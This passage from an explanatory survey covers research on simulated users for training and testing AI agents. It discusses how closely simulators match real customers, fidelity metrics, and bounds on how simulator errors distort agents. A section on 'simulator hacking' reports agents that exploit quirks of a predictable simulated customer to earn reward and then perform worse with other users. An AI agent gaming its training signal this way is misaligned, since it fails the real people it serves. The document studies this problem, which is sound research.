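In the first stage, the model was trained on 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations to predict users' messages, as UserLM does. The conversations contain no reasoning, so the model largely stopped reasoning before it answered. On one test, the original 9-billion-parameter model wrote a median of 540 words of reasoning and scored 60.7. After this training, it wrote 56 words and scored 25.7.

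The second stage used 2,155 conversations from ThoughtTrace to teach the model to write a thought before each message. The finished simulator wrote a median of 583 words of reasoning and scored 63.0 on the same test. Without the second stage, RL brought the score back only to 36.0.

The third stage was RL on 24 tasks at once. Of these, 23 came from an existing suite that covers conversation, role play, social reasoning and predicting people's judgements. The researchers added a task of their own to teach 13 kinds of behaviour that make a user harder to help:

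| Behaviour | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|
| Hidden criteria | Judges the answer by a standard it never mentioned |
| Shifting goalposts | Adds or tightens requirements once the agent has made progress |
| Unhelpful answers | Ignores the agent's questions or answers only part of them |
| Insisting on the impossible | Keeps asking for something after the agent has explained that it can't be done |
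| Vagueness, then blame | Leaves out a detail and faults the agent for not guessing it |
| Switching goals | Moves to a new request before the first is settled |
| Piling on restrictions | Rules out the options that the agent's solution depends on |
| False premises | Treats an unsupported or wrong claim as established |
| Vague impatience | Complains or demands speed without saying what is wrong |
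| Abandonment | Drops a request before it is resolved |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts an earlier statement without acknowledging it |
| Overloading | Packs many demands into one message |
| Belittling | Uses contempt or entitlement to put pressure on the agent |

The researchers' own expectations shaped much of the list. They gave GPT-5.6 a list of 16 uncooperative behaviours to look for in the ThoughtTrace conversations, then had it merge the results into 13. GPT-5.6 could propose new categories but did so for only 0.5% of its annotations, and all of these were merged into existing categories in the final list. Hidden criteria were by far the most common behaviour, at 41% of the cases counted. Because the search was for uncooperative behaviour, the list does little to address two of Lin and Tomlin's complaints. None of the 13 users simply fails to understand an explanation or forgets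 what the agent told it.

To practise these behaviours, MIMESIS played customers in published customer-support scenarios, opposite a support agent that did not change during training. Each scenario called for one of the behaviours, except that a third of them asked for an ordinary customer. GPT-5.5 graded the conversations on whether the behaviour appeared (e), whether it came at a suitable point (p), whether the conversation sounded natural (n) and whether the customer stuck to the facts of the scenario (c). The reward was

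r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5,

which the researchers halved if the model described the behaviour and did not act it out. At the start of training, the larger model did this in 41% of conversations, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...", but it had mostly stopped within 50 training steps. The formula gives little weight to the facts. If each grade runs from 0 to 1, a customer who contradicts the scenario entirely can still earn 0.9. In practice, the grades for sticking to the facts hardly changed during training, and customers with no assigned behaviour remained cooperative.

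### The same agent with real and simulated customers

Phan and colleagues report the comparison with real people that was missing for UserLM. They had people and language models work through τ-bench tasks with the same agent, based on GPT-5.5. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer, it succeeded between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time, so it failed less than half as often as with people. With the untrained Qwen3.5 models as customers, its success rate was about 15 or 16 percentage points lower than with people.

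The simulators trained for the role all came within 10.3 points of the human result. MIMESIS matched it best when the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each group. Its larger version differed from the human result by an average of 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. On the User-Sim Index, a broader measure of resemblance to human users, MIMESIS scored about the same as the best earlier simulator.

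MIMESIS can also exaggerate a persona. In one τ-bench task, the customer is a private person who is reluctant to share information unless necessary. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave both as soon as the agent asked. The smaller version of MIMESIS hesitated and then cooperated, much like the person. The larger version kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer. An agent that practised with many customers like this one might learn to give up on people who only wanted an explanation.

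### Agents trained with MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues then froze the larger MIMESIS simulator and used it to train an agent with 8 billion parameters. They also trained the same agent by the same RL method with GPT-5.5 as the user. Both agents trained in five environments, including travel planning, persuasion and τ-bench, and were tested in those five and three new ones, with nine other simulators as users. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored 29.54 on average, compared with 26.10 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5. It scored higher with each of the nine simulators, by between 1.46 and 4.55 points.

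The improvement varied by environment. The average score rose from 6.3 to 20.5 in FunctionGym, but only from 14.1 to 15.6 in the τ-bench environment. The environments also use different reward scales, which makes the overall mean hard to interpret, so the researchers also ranked five versions of the agent within each environment. This gave the same order. The version trained with MIMESIS had an average rank of 2.15, compared with 3.42 for the one trained with GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the person being persuaded and the environment gave every agent zero, so that set of results is effectively missing.

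A further experiment made use of the simulator's private thoughts. After each conversation, a coaching model read the thought and the message that had followed one of the agent's replies, and wrote a short note on how the reply could have been better. In one example, the agent was supposed to argue against compulsory climate reporting by companies but kept agreeing with a user who supported it. The note advised it to acknowledge the value of transparency and then ask whether that required a law. For each word of the original reply, the researchers calculated

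Δ = log π(word | conversation, note) − log π(word | conversation),

which is positive if the note makes the word more likely. Training then reinforced the words with a high Δ more strongly than the rest. This raised the mean score to 31.09. The agent needs no notes or thoughts once training is over, but in training it adapts to what the simulator writes about its own reactions, which may differ from what real users think.

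Phan and colleagues tested all of these agents only on simulators, not on people, and they acknowledge that simulators from different companies may share the same biases. They ran no comparison with human judges like Suh and colleagues'. The Overcooked results are a reason for caution, because tests with clones did not reveal a large difference between two agents that appeared when they played with people.

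## How closely simulated users match real ones

A simulated user can resemble a real one in four ways. It can write in similar words, behave similarly over a whole conversation, lead the agent to similar task outcomes, or give the agent similar ratings. A simulator can match people in some of these ways but not others. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer in τ-bench, the agent's success rate at each level of difficulty differed from its rate with human customers by about as much as it differed between two groups of people. But Claude's messages were very different from the ones people wrote, which a developer who checked only success rates would miss.

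This example comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks, then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, was the same throughout. Three separate groups of participants each covered every task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from each other.

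### Tone, timing and reactions to mistakes

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, answered in full sentences and wrote that it couldn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

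Across the whole study, people wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used words such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" in 49% of its messages, and people used them in 15.3%. Simulators also tend to give facts too early or give too many at once. UserLM-8B, the model trained on users' messages, included an average of 2.2 more identifiers (such as order numbers and email addresses) per message than people did, at 4.8 compared with 2.6.

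Simulated customers also react mildly when something goes wrong. When the agent opened the wrong reservation in an airline task, the human customer answered "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologised for not knowing the right number and suggested adding three bags to another booking. Overall, GPT-4o changed its request or approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, and simulators used less accusatory language than people did. Zhou and colleagues counted these patterns in all messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake, so the figures reflect general behaviour more than reactions to particular errors.

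To score each feature, the researchers used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If M is the simulator's value for the feature and H the human value,

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6, and for its short messages, 100 × (2 × 1) / (1 + 29) = 6.7. A perfect match scores 100. The researchers averaged the scores within four groups of features: communication style, information, clarification and reactions to errors.

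The score depends only on the ratio between the two values, so a simulator that does something twice as often as people scores 66.7 whether the behaviour is common or rare. The formula also compares averages, so if a few real customers said "please" in every message and the rest never did, a simulator that made every customer say it occasionally could still score 100.

### Comparing the whole range of users

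Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) address the problem with averages in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took real coding and writing conversations from WildChat, a large collection of people's exchanges with a chatbot, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described each user's writing style and how they made requests, responded and gave background information. The researchers converted these descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar behaviour received similar numbers, and sorted them into 500 clusters. To check the clusters, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster. The participants picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

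If P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster c, and M is the average of P and Q, the distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log [P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log [Q(c) / M(c)].

The distance is zero if the shares are identical, and it rises when a simulator misses common human behaviour or adds behaviour that people rarely show. Two sets of real users with similar goals were 0.028 apart on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator on coding, was 0.246 from real users there and 0.466 on writing. It missed the terse, businesslike commands of many programmers and added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm.

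When Mehri and colleagues compared the text of the conversations without first describing the behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users. The simulated users had the same goals as the real ones, so they used much of the same vocabulary.

Many of the simulators also behaved like each other, especially those from the same model family, so an agent that does well with several of them has passed fewer independent tests than there are simulators. Mixing simulators helped somewhat. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the distance on coding to 0.226, from 0.246 and 0.248 for the two models alone.

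A stricter test is whether a trained classifier can tell simulated conversations from real ones. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), at Google, built one for *ConvApparel*, a collection of 4,146 conversations between 897 paid participants and AI shopping assistants. They tested three simulators based on Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, the second also saw similar human conversations as examples, and the third was trained on the human conversations. The second and third were much closer to people than the first on most of the measured features, such as message length and how often they accepted a recommendation. Even so, the classifier gave conversations from all three simulators an average probability of only 0.004 of being human.

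A much simpler classifier, which looked only at words and pairs of words, was right 92% of the time, so wording is usually enough to identify a simulator. These differences may not matter for training an agent. In Google's summary of *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) mention flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking as signs of a simulator, but leave open how much realism an agent needs in training. A classifier's accuracy also depends on which simulators it was trained on. One that had learned to recognise only the simulator with written instructions mistook about 96% of the trained simulator's conversations for human ones.

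### Meeting an unfamiliar agent

An agent changes during training, so a useful simulator has to react plausibly to behaviour absent from its data. Meshi and colleagues designed their data collection to test this. They randomly assigned about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched the catalogue poorly. Participants reported more frustration and less satisfaction with it.

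The researchers then built simulators from only the conversations with the good assistant and had them talk to the bad one. These simulators became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The simulator with only written instructions mostly stayed polite and patient, although its instructions told it to leave if it felt too annoyed.

This is encouraging for simulators built from human data, but the evidence is limited. A language model estimated the simulated users' frustration, and when Meshi and colleagues checked it against people's own reports, it exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. The test also covered only one kind of bad assistant, so it doesn't show how the simulators would react if an agent in training became, for example, long-winded or pushy.

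### Task outcomes

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people, but less often with the four models specially trained to behave like people or users. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those four models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

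Overall success rates can agree by accident, because errors on hard tasks may cancel errors on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, based on the agent's average success across all the simulators, and calculated an expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|.

Here n_b is the number of tasks at level b, N is the total number of tasks, and the two p's are the agent's success rates with simulated and human users. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy. With simulated users, the agent solves 30% of the hard tasks and 90% of the easy ones. With people, it solves 50% of the hard tasks and 70% of the easy ones. The overall success rate is 60% with both kinds of user, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

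*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated users and 50.6% of the time with American participants who described their everyday English as mostly standard. Although these rates were nearly equal, the calibration error for that group was 11.7 points.

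For all American participants together, it was 15.1 points. The largest discrepancies came at two levels of difficulty. The agent failed all five simulated attempts at each of the hardest tasks, but solved those tasks 30.8% of the time with people. It solved another set of tasks 60% of the time in simulation, but only 39.0% with people.

How the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the first discrepancy. An agent that can solve a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so more simulated attempts might have produced some successes. Task choice is a poor explanation for the second discrepancy. The agent averaged about 68% across all the retail tasks, so chance alone would be more likely to raise a score of 60% on a second set of attempts than to lower it. But each level contained only three tasks, so one unusual task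 could make a large difference.

The choice of simulator also affects the result. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Part of this 8.9-point gap could be noise, because results varied by more than 3 points across the three runs of each set. Still, a developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could easily mistake the simulator's effect for an improvement in the agent.

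Simulated conversations also fail for different reasons than real ones. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. The user alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. The two kinds of conversation were similar in length. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would find many mistakes in the agent's actions, but could miss how often it fails to recover when a customer misunderstands or leaves something out.

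### Differences between groups of speakers

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most of their groups. They divided the American participants by age and dialect, comparing White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with AAVE speakers, 11.2 percentage points less than with Standard American English speakers. The calibration error was 20.3 points for AAVE speakers and 11.7 for Standard American English speakers.

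The difference between dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 or over, where success rates were 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, though that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Race and dialect coincide completely in this design, so the study can't separate the effect of how people write from other differences between the groups.

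Outside the United States, all participants were between 18 and 34. The table compares them with Americans of the same age:

| Group, aged 18–34 | Calibration error, in points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| United States, AAVE | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The calibration errors all come from comparing different people with the same simulated users, who had no stated nationality.

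Telling the simulator whom to play did not reliably help. Instructing GPT-4o to play someone with a typical Indian name who lives in Mumbai lowered the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points. Equivalent instructions raised the error by 8.6 points for Kenyans and made almost no difference for Nigerians. Telling the simulator to use fewer polite phrases improved the match for Indians, Kenyans and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but worsened it for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English.

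### Ratings

Zhou and colleagues' participants also filled in a survey about the agent after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 then rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the experience higher than the participants did, by 1.11 points on a three-point scale for how human-like the agent was and by 0.83 points on a five-point question about using the agent again. It gave slightly lower scores than the participants for whether the agent had completed the task.

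τ-bench's own score, which comes from a program that checks the shop's database and the agent's answers, also disagreed with people. Participants judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program failed. They judged 33% of those it passed as failures or only partial successes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the score does not capture quality as people perceive it. The participants aren't an infallible standard either, because they couldn't see the database. Some may have believed an agent that wrongly claimed to have changed an order.

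Simulated and human ratings disagree partly because a transcript doesn't capture everything a user felt. In *ConvApparel*, shoppers reviewed each conversation and reported how satisfied or frustrated they had felt at every turn. Meshi and colleagues compared these reports with a language model's estimates using Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings and is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for no relationship. For satisfaction, τ between the model and the shoppers was only 0.165. Other people who read the transcripts did no better, at 0.155, though they agreed fairly well with the model, at 0.579. A developer who replaced the model with human readers would therefore still miss much of what the shoppers had felt.

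Agreement looks better when researchers average over many conversations. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowdworkers used nine AI assistants for maths tutoring or writing documents. GPT-4o then played the user in similar conversations, and a language model rated the assistants. The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type, and compared the groups' ranking with the ranking from human ratings. With a plain role-play prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. When GPT-4o also received a detailed profile of the user, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

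These profiles came from the real conversations that the simulations were meant to match, and described what each person understood or wanted and how they wrote. A developer simulating new users has no such record, so the correlations are probably higher than that developer would get. The simulators also still struggled to avoid formal maths notation and to imitate grammatical mistakes, which shows that similar ratings don't require similar wording.

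A simulator's average ratings can correlate well with those of real users even if it can't predict one person's opinion. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, they rated it differently in 85.3% of cases. In 35.3%, only one of them reached the right answer.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores from 0 to 100:

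USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

D1 to D4 are the Dice scores for communication style, information, clarification and reactions to errors. Eval is 100 × (1 − MAE), where MAE is the average gap between simulated and human ratings after every survey scale has been converted to run from 0 to 1. For the highest-scoring simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, the calculation is

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0.

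People score 92.7 when compared with other people. DeepSeek-V3.1 comes fairly close to them in how it gives information and reacts to errors, but it scores only 45.1 on communication style, compared with 87.4 for people.

An average can hide large differences between a simulator's scores on different parts of the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a calibration error of 0.081, the same as people compared with each other, but scores 26.4 for communication style and 60.3 overall. Claude 3 Haiku comes closest to people's ratings but has the lowest score for communication style. Scores also vary more on some of the six parts than on others. GPT-3.5-turbo has by far the worst calibration error, 0.339, but still scores 66 for calibration, which is higher than any simulator's score for communication style. A simulator's rank therefore depends largely on its behaviour.

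More capable models do not reliably make better simulated users, which broadly fits Naous and colleagues' finding that better assistants made worse ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 59.2. The index tended to rise with general ability only in the GPT series, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

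### Why the rankings disagree

Seven simulators appear in both Zhou and colleagues' study and Mehri and colleagues' comparison. A lower distance and a higher index both mean a closer match:

| Simulator | Distance, coding | Distance, writing | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 | 61.7 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.334 | 0.533 | 62.4 |
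| gpt-oss-120b | 0.343 | 0.537 | 67.8 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 | 62.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 | 64.6 |

On coding, the ranking by distance is almost the reverse of the ranking on the index. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest distance of all 24 simulators but ranks 27th of 31 on the index. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to simulate people, has the second-smallest distance but ranks last on the index.

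The tasks are probably one reason. In τ-bench, the simulated customer must keep track of names, order numbers and conditional preferences, and give them at the right moment. A user who wants code has a looser role. HumanLM-opinion scores only 19.5 for how it gives information in τ-bench, but this weakness may matter much less in an open-ended chat.

The studies also measure different things. Mehri and colleagues compare the whole range of users and deliberately ignore details of wording, while the index compares averages, counts particular words and punctuation, and includes task outcomes and ratings. UserLM-8B has a further advantage on the distance measure because its training data came from WildChat, the source of the real conversations in that test. A developer choosing a simulator would do better to look for a study with tasks similar to their own than to combine the two rankings.

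Findings also conflict on whether detailed prompts help. Profiles improved the ratings in *SimulatorArena*, but when Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Over 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, well past the human 6%, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. The *SimulatorArena* profiles described each user separately, whereas Zhou and colleagues' prompt gave every customer the same list of human traits, which the model then overdid.

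### How real the human users are

The human participants in most of these studies were also playing a role. Zhou and colleagues paid participants to act out an assigned customer's goals, and Seshadri and colleagues gave them similar instructions. Someone who doesn't own the air purifier has little reason to get angry about it, so real customers may differ from simulated ones even more than these participants did. But participants can also misread the assignment or overlook one of its requests, while real customers usually know what they want. This may explain some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to users. If so, the agent would do better with real customers than with the participants.

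Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen their human conversations, keeping only those where it judged that participants had played their role properly and answered the survey with care. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. The screening removes careless work but may also remove some of the untidiness of real people.

Mehri and colleagues avoid the problem of acting because the WildChat users had their own goals. But the researchers gave their simulators a summary of each goal, which GPT-4o had written after the real conversation ended. A simulated user therefore starts with a goal that the real person may have worked out only during the conversation.

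Later audits of τ-bench, including one by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, found problems with the tasks and the scoring. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that people and simulators faced the same tasks. The comparison of wording and behaviour is therefore reasonably reliable. The comparison of success rates is less so, because Yao and colleagues refined the instructions in test conversations with simulated customers. An instruction that a language model always reads in one way may still be ambiguous to people. If a person reads it differently, the scoring program would fail an agent that did exactly what that person asked.

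## What agents learn from simulated users

Only some differences between simulated and real users change what an agent learns. A simulated customer who says "please" too often may do no harm, but one who states every detail unprompted can leave the agent with no reason to ask questions.

### A question that stops paying

Suppose an agent can either ask a clarifying question or act on the user's first message. Asking costs 0.10, for the user's time, and leads to success, worth 1, in 95% of cases. Its value is therefore 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Acting at once succeeds only if the first message contained every detail the agent needed. Let simulated users volunteer every detail 96% of the time, and people 50% of the time. The average rewards are then:

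| Policy | With simulated users | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask first | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Always act at once | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Ask only if something is missing | 0.994 | 0.925 |

If the agent considers only the first two policies, training in simulation selects acting at once, which earns 0.11 more than asking there but 0.35 less with people. Acting at once earns more only when over 85% of users volunteer everything, so training can select the right policy even if the simulator is inaccurate. If simulated users volunteered everything 80% of the time, 30 points more often than real people do, training would still favour asking. It would also favour asking if 24% of the current simulated users were replaced with ones as reticent as real people.

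The third policy is the best with either kind of user, but it requires the agent to notice when something is missing. In simulation, this skill raises the reward by only 0.034 over acting at once, compared with 0.425 with people. The agent also gets little practice at it. If the training algorithm compares conversations in groups of eight, 72% of the groups contain no simulated user who left anything out (0.96⁸ ≈ 0.72).

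### How far apart the returns can be

A general bound limits how much a simulator's errors can distort an agent's score. It measures those errors by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of replies. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no replies in common. The bound assumes that the distributions of simulated and real replies are at most ε apart at every point the agent can reach in a conversation. It also assumes that the total reward for a conversation is between 0 and 1, and that identical transcripts earn identical rewards.

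Now imagine the agent in two conversations side by side, one with a simulated user and one with a real one. If two distributions are ε apart, it is possible to draw one reply from each so that the two replies are the same with probability 1 − ε. When they are the same, the agent has identical text in front of it and can give the same answer in both conversations. The next pair of replies then matches with probability at least 1 − ε, and so on. After H user replies, the two conversations are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. If they are identical they earn the same reward, and if not, their rewards differ by at most 1. Therefore

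|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

With ε = 0.05 and H = 10, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time in simulation might succeed with as few as 40% of people.

This is the worst case, in which any departure from the real conversation can turn full success into complete failure. The toy case reaches it because only one message matters, and the simulated reward for acting at once is too high by exactly ε, which is 0.46. In most conversations, many differences don't affect the outcome, and a distance that counts them all makes the bound useless. Meshi and colleagues' simplest classifier distinguished simulated from human shopping conversations 92% of the time. On an even mix of the two, that accuracy implies a distance of at least 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84 between whole conversations, mostly from differences in wording. A developer would rather have an ε that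 counts only the differences that affect the task, such as whether the customer gave the order number.

The assumption about "every conversation the agent can reach" is harder to check. Developers usually estimate ε by comparing simulated replies with the recorded replies in old logs, which contain only the situations that earlier agents created. Suppose a shop's old agent always asked for confirmation before changing an order, so the logs contain no customer reactions to a change made without asking. A simulator built from these logs might have an ε of 0.02 in ordinary exchanges, which gives a bound of 0.18 over ten replies. If training then produces an agent that changes orders without asking, and the simulated reactions are 0.5 away from customers' real ones, that single turn raises the bound to 1 − 0.98⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 0.58. Developers could not detect this error from the logs.

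Suh and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their simulator, which they built from messages that real users wrote to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. One remedy they propose is to start each simulation partway through a real conversation and simulate only a few turns. With two simulated replies instead of ten, the bound at ε = 0.05 falls from 0.40 to about 0.10. However, an agent that sees only one or two more replies may not learn that asking a question can lead to a better result later. The remedy also limits only how far errors can build up. The real openings come from conversations with an older agent, so they don't include the situations that only the new agent creates.

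To retrain the simulator, the developer deploys the improved agent, records how people respond to it, and updates the simulator before the next round of training. This requires some of the human data collection that simulation was supposed to avoid, so Suh and colleagues suggest doing it only occasionally, between longer periods of simulated practice. Their experiments used real opening messages but did not test retraining or simulations that start later in a conversation.

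### Simulator hacking

In the toy case, the agent fails with people because its practice never required it to ask questions. In simulator hacking, the agent finds behaviour that earns reward because of a quirk of the simulated user, such as a phrasing that reliably gets one language model to give extra hints. An agent that never learned to ask may stop improving with people, whereas further training can make an agent that hacks its simulator worse at serving anyone else.

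In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested for simulator hacking by changing how predictable the simulated user was. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent on customer-service tasks, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. They set the customer's temperature to 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in another. Temperature, T, controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. The model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1.0, the more likely one is chosen 98% of the time at 0.1.

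The agent with the predictable, low-temperature customer earned more reward during training and reached a high level of it sooner. Zeng and colleagues tested both agents at intervals on τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. On retail tasks, the low-temperature agent's score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The high-temperature agent's score held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, the low-temperature agent's score did not fall.

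Higher training reward is weak evidence of hacking, because predictable customers are easier to serve. The decline with GPT-4.1 but not DeepSeek-V3.2 is much better evidence that the agent had come to depend on its training partner, though it does not show how. A program calculated the reward from the state of a database, so the agent could not have raised it by pleasing a judge. The agent may have learned to draw hints out of DeepSeek-V3.2, as Zeng and colleagues suspect, or it may have lost the ability to handle replies it no longer encountered. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, so the size of the decline with people is unknown.

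The experiment is a reason to distrust any test that uses the same simulated user as training, including the one behind Zeng and colleagues' main result. Their best agent solved 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the untrained model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, though they did use the higher temperature for that training run.

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to make simulated users more diverse. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) argues that one persona can then behave in radically different ways from one conversation to the next, so the developer cannot tell whether the persona or chance caused a result. It proposes describing each simulated user by 23 values that cover demographics, behaviour and current emotions, and varying the phrasing of the request separately. This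 problem matters more for evaluation than for training, since an agent can learn from varied users even if nobody knows what caused the variation.

A more serious limit for training is that raising the temperature mainly shifts probability among messages the model was already likely to write. If a model playing a customer usually opens with "I need to dispute a charge", a higher temperature will vary the wording but may rarely produce "help pls". Zeng and colleagues regard temperature as only a first step, and suggest using several different models as customers, giving them varied personas and having them interrupt or make mistakes.

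### An experiment that changed only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what human data adds. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent with four simulated users, all based on the same 14-billion-parameter model and given a short summary of what the user wanted. The first wrote every message from a role-play prompt. The second started from a real user's opening message and role-played the rest. The third also received a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth, which also started from a real opening message, had been trained on users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations. Conversations lasted up to five rounds, then two judge models scored the agent from 0 to 10. The judges knew what the user wanted, but the agent had to work it out.

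In the study with people, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each turn they chose between replies from two agents, shown side by side, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. The agent trained with plain role-play beat the untrained agent 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), and the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat it 58.1% of the time (54.3 to 61.8). In a direct comparison, participants chose the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the one trained with role-play 57.3% of the time (53.4 to 61.1). They often described the agent trained with role-play as thorough but stiff and heavy on bullet points. They found the other more personal and better at using the context, although some thought its replies were too long or too literary.

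The role-play-trained agent had nevertheless improved greatly by the standards of its training. Suh and colleagues paired every agent with every simulated user, including a fifth built from later WildChat conversations that no agent had trained with. The table gives the judges' average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained agent | Trained with role-play | Trained with role-play, real openings | Trained with role-play, real openings and personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
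|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, real openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When tested with the plain role-play user, the agent trained with plain role-play and the agent trained with the fine-tuned user look equally good. When tested with the two fine-tuned users, they score about ten points apart. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator therefore ranked them correctly, at a fraction of the cost of a study with people. But it overstated the benefit of role-play training. With the fine-tuned users, the role-play-trained agent scored 12 points above the untrained one, while human participants had no overall preference between the two. Judge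 scores and human choices are different measures, but a developer who relied on this test alone would have expected people to notice an improvement.

The gap between the two agents that Suh and colleagues compared also grew as conversations with the realistic, fine-tuned user went on. Both agents did worse in later turns, but the one trained with role-play and real openings declined faster. It did not decline with the simulated user it had trained with. This is what one would expect if errors in the simulated replies compound.

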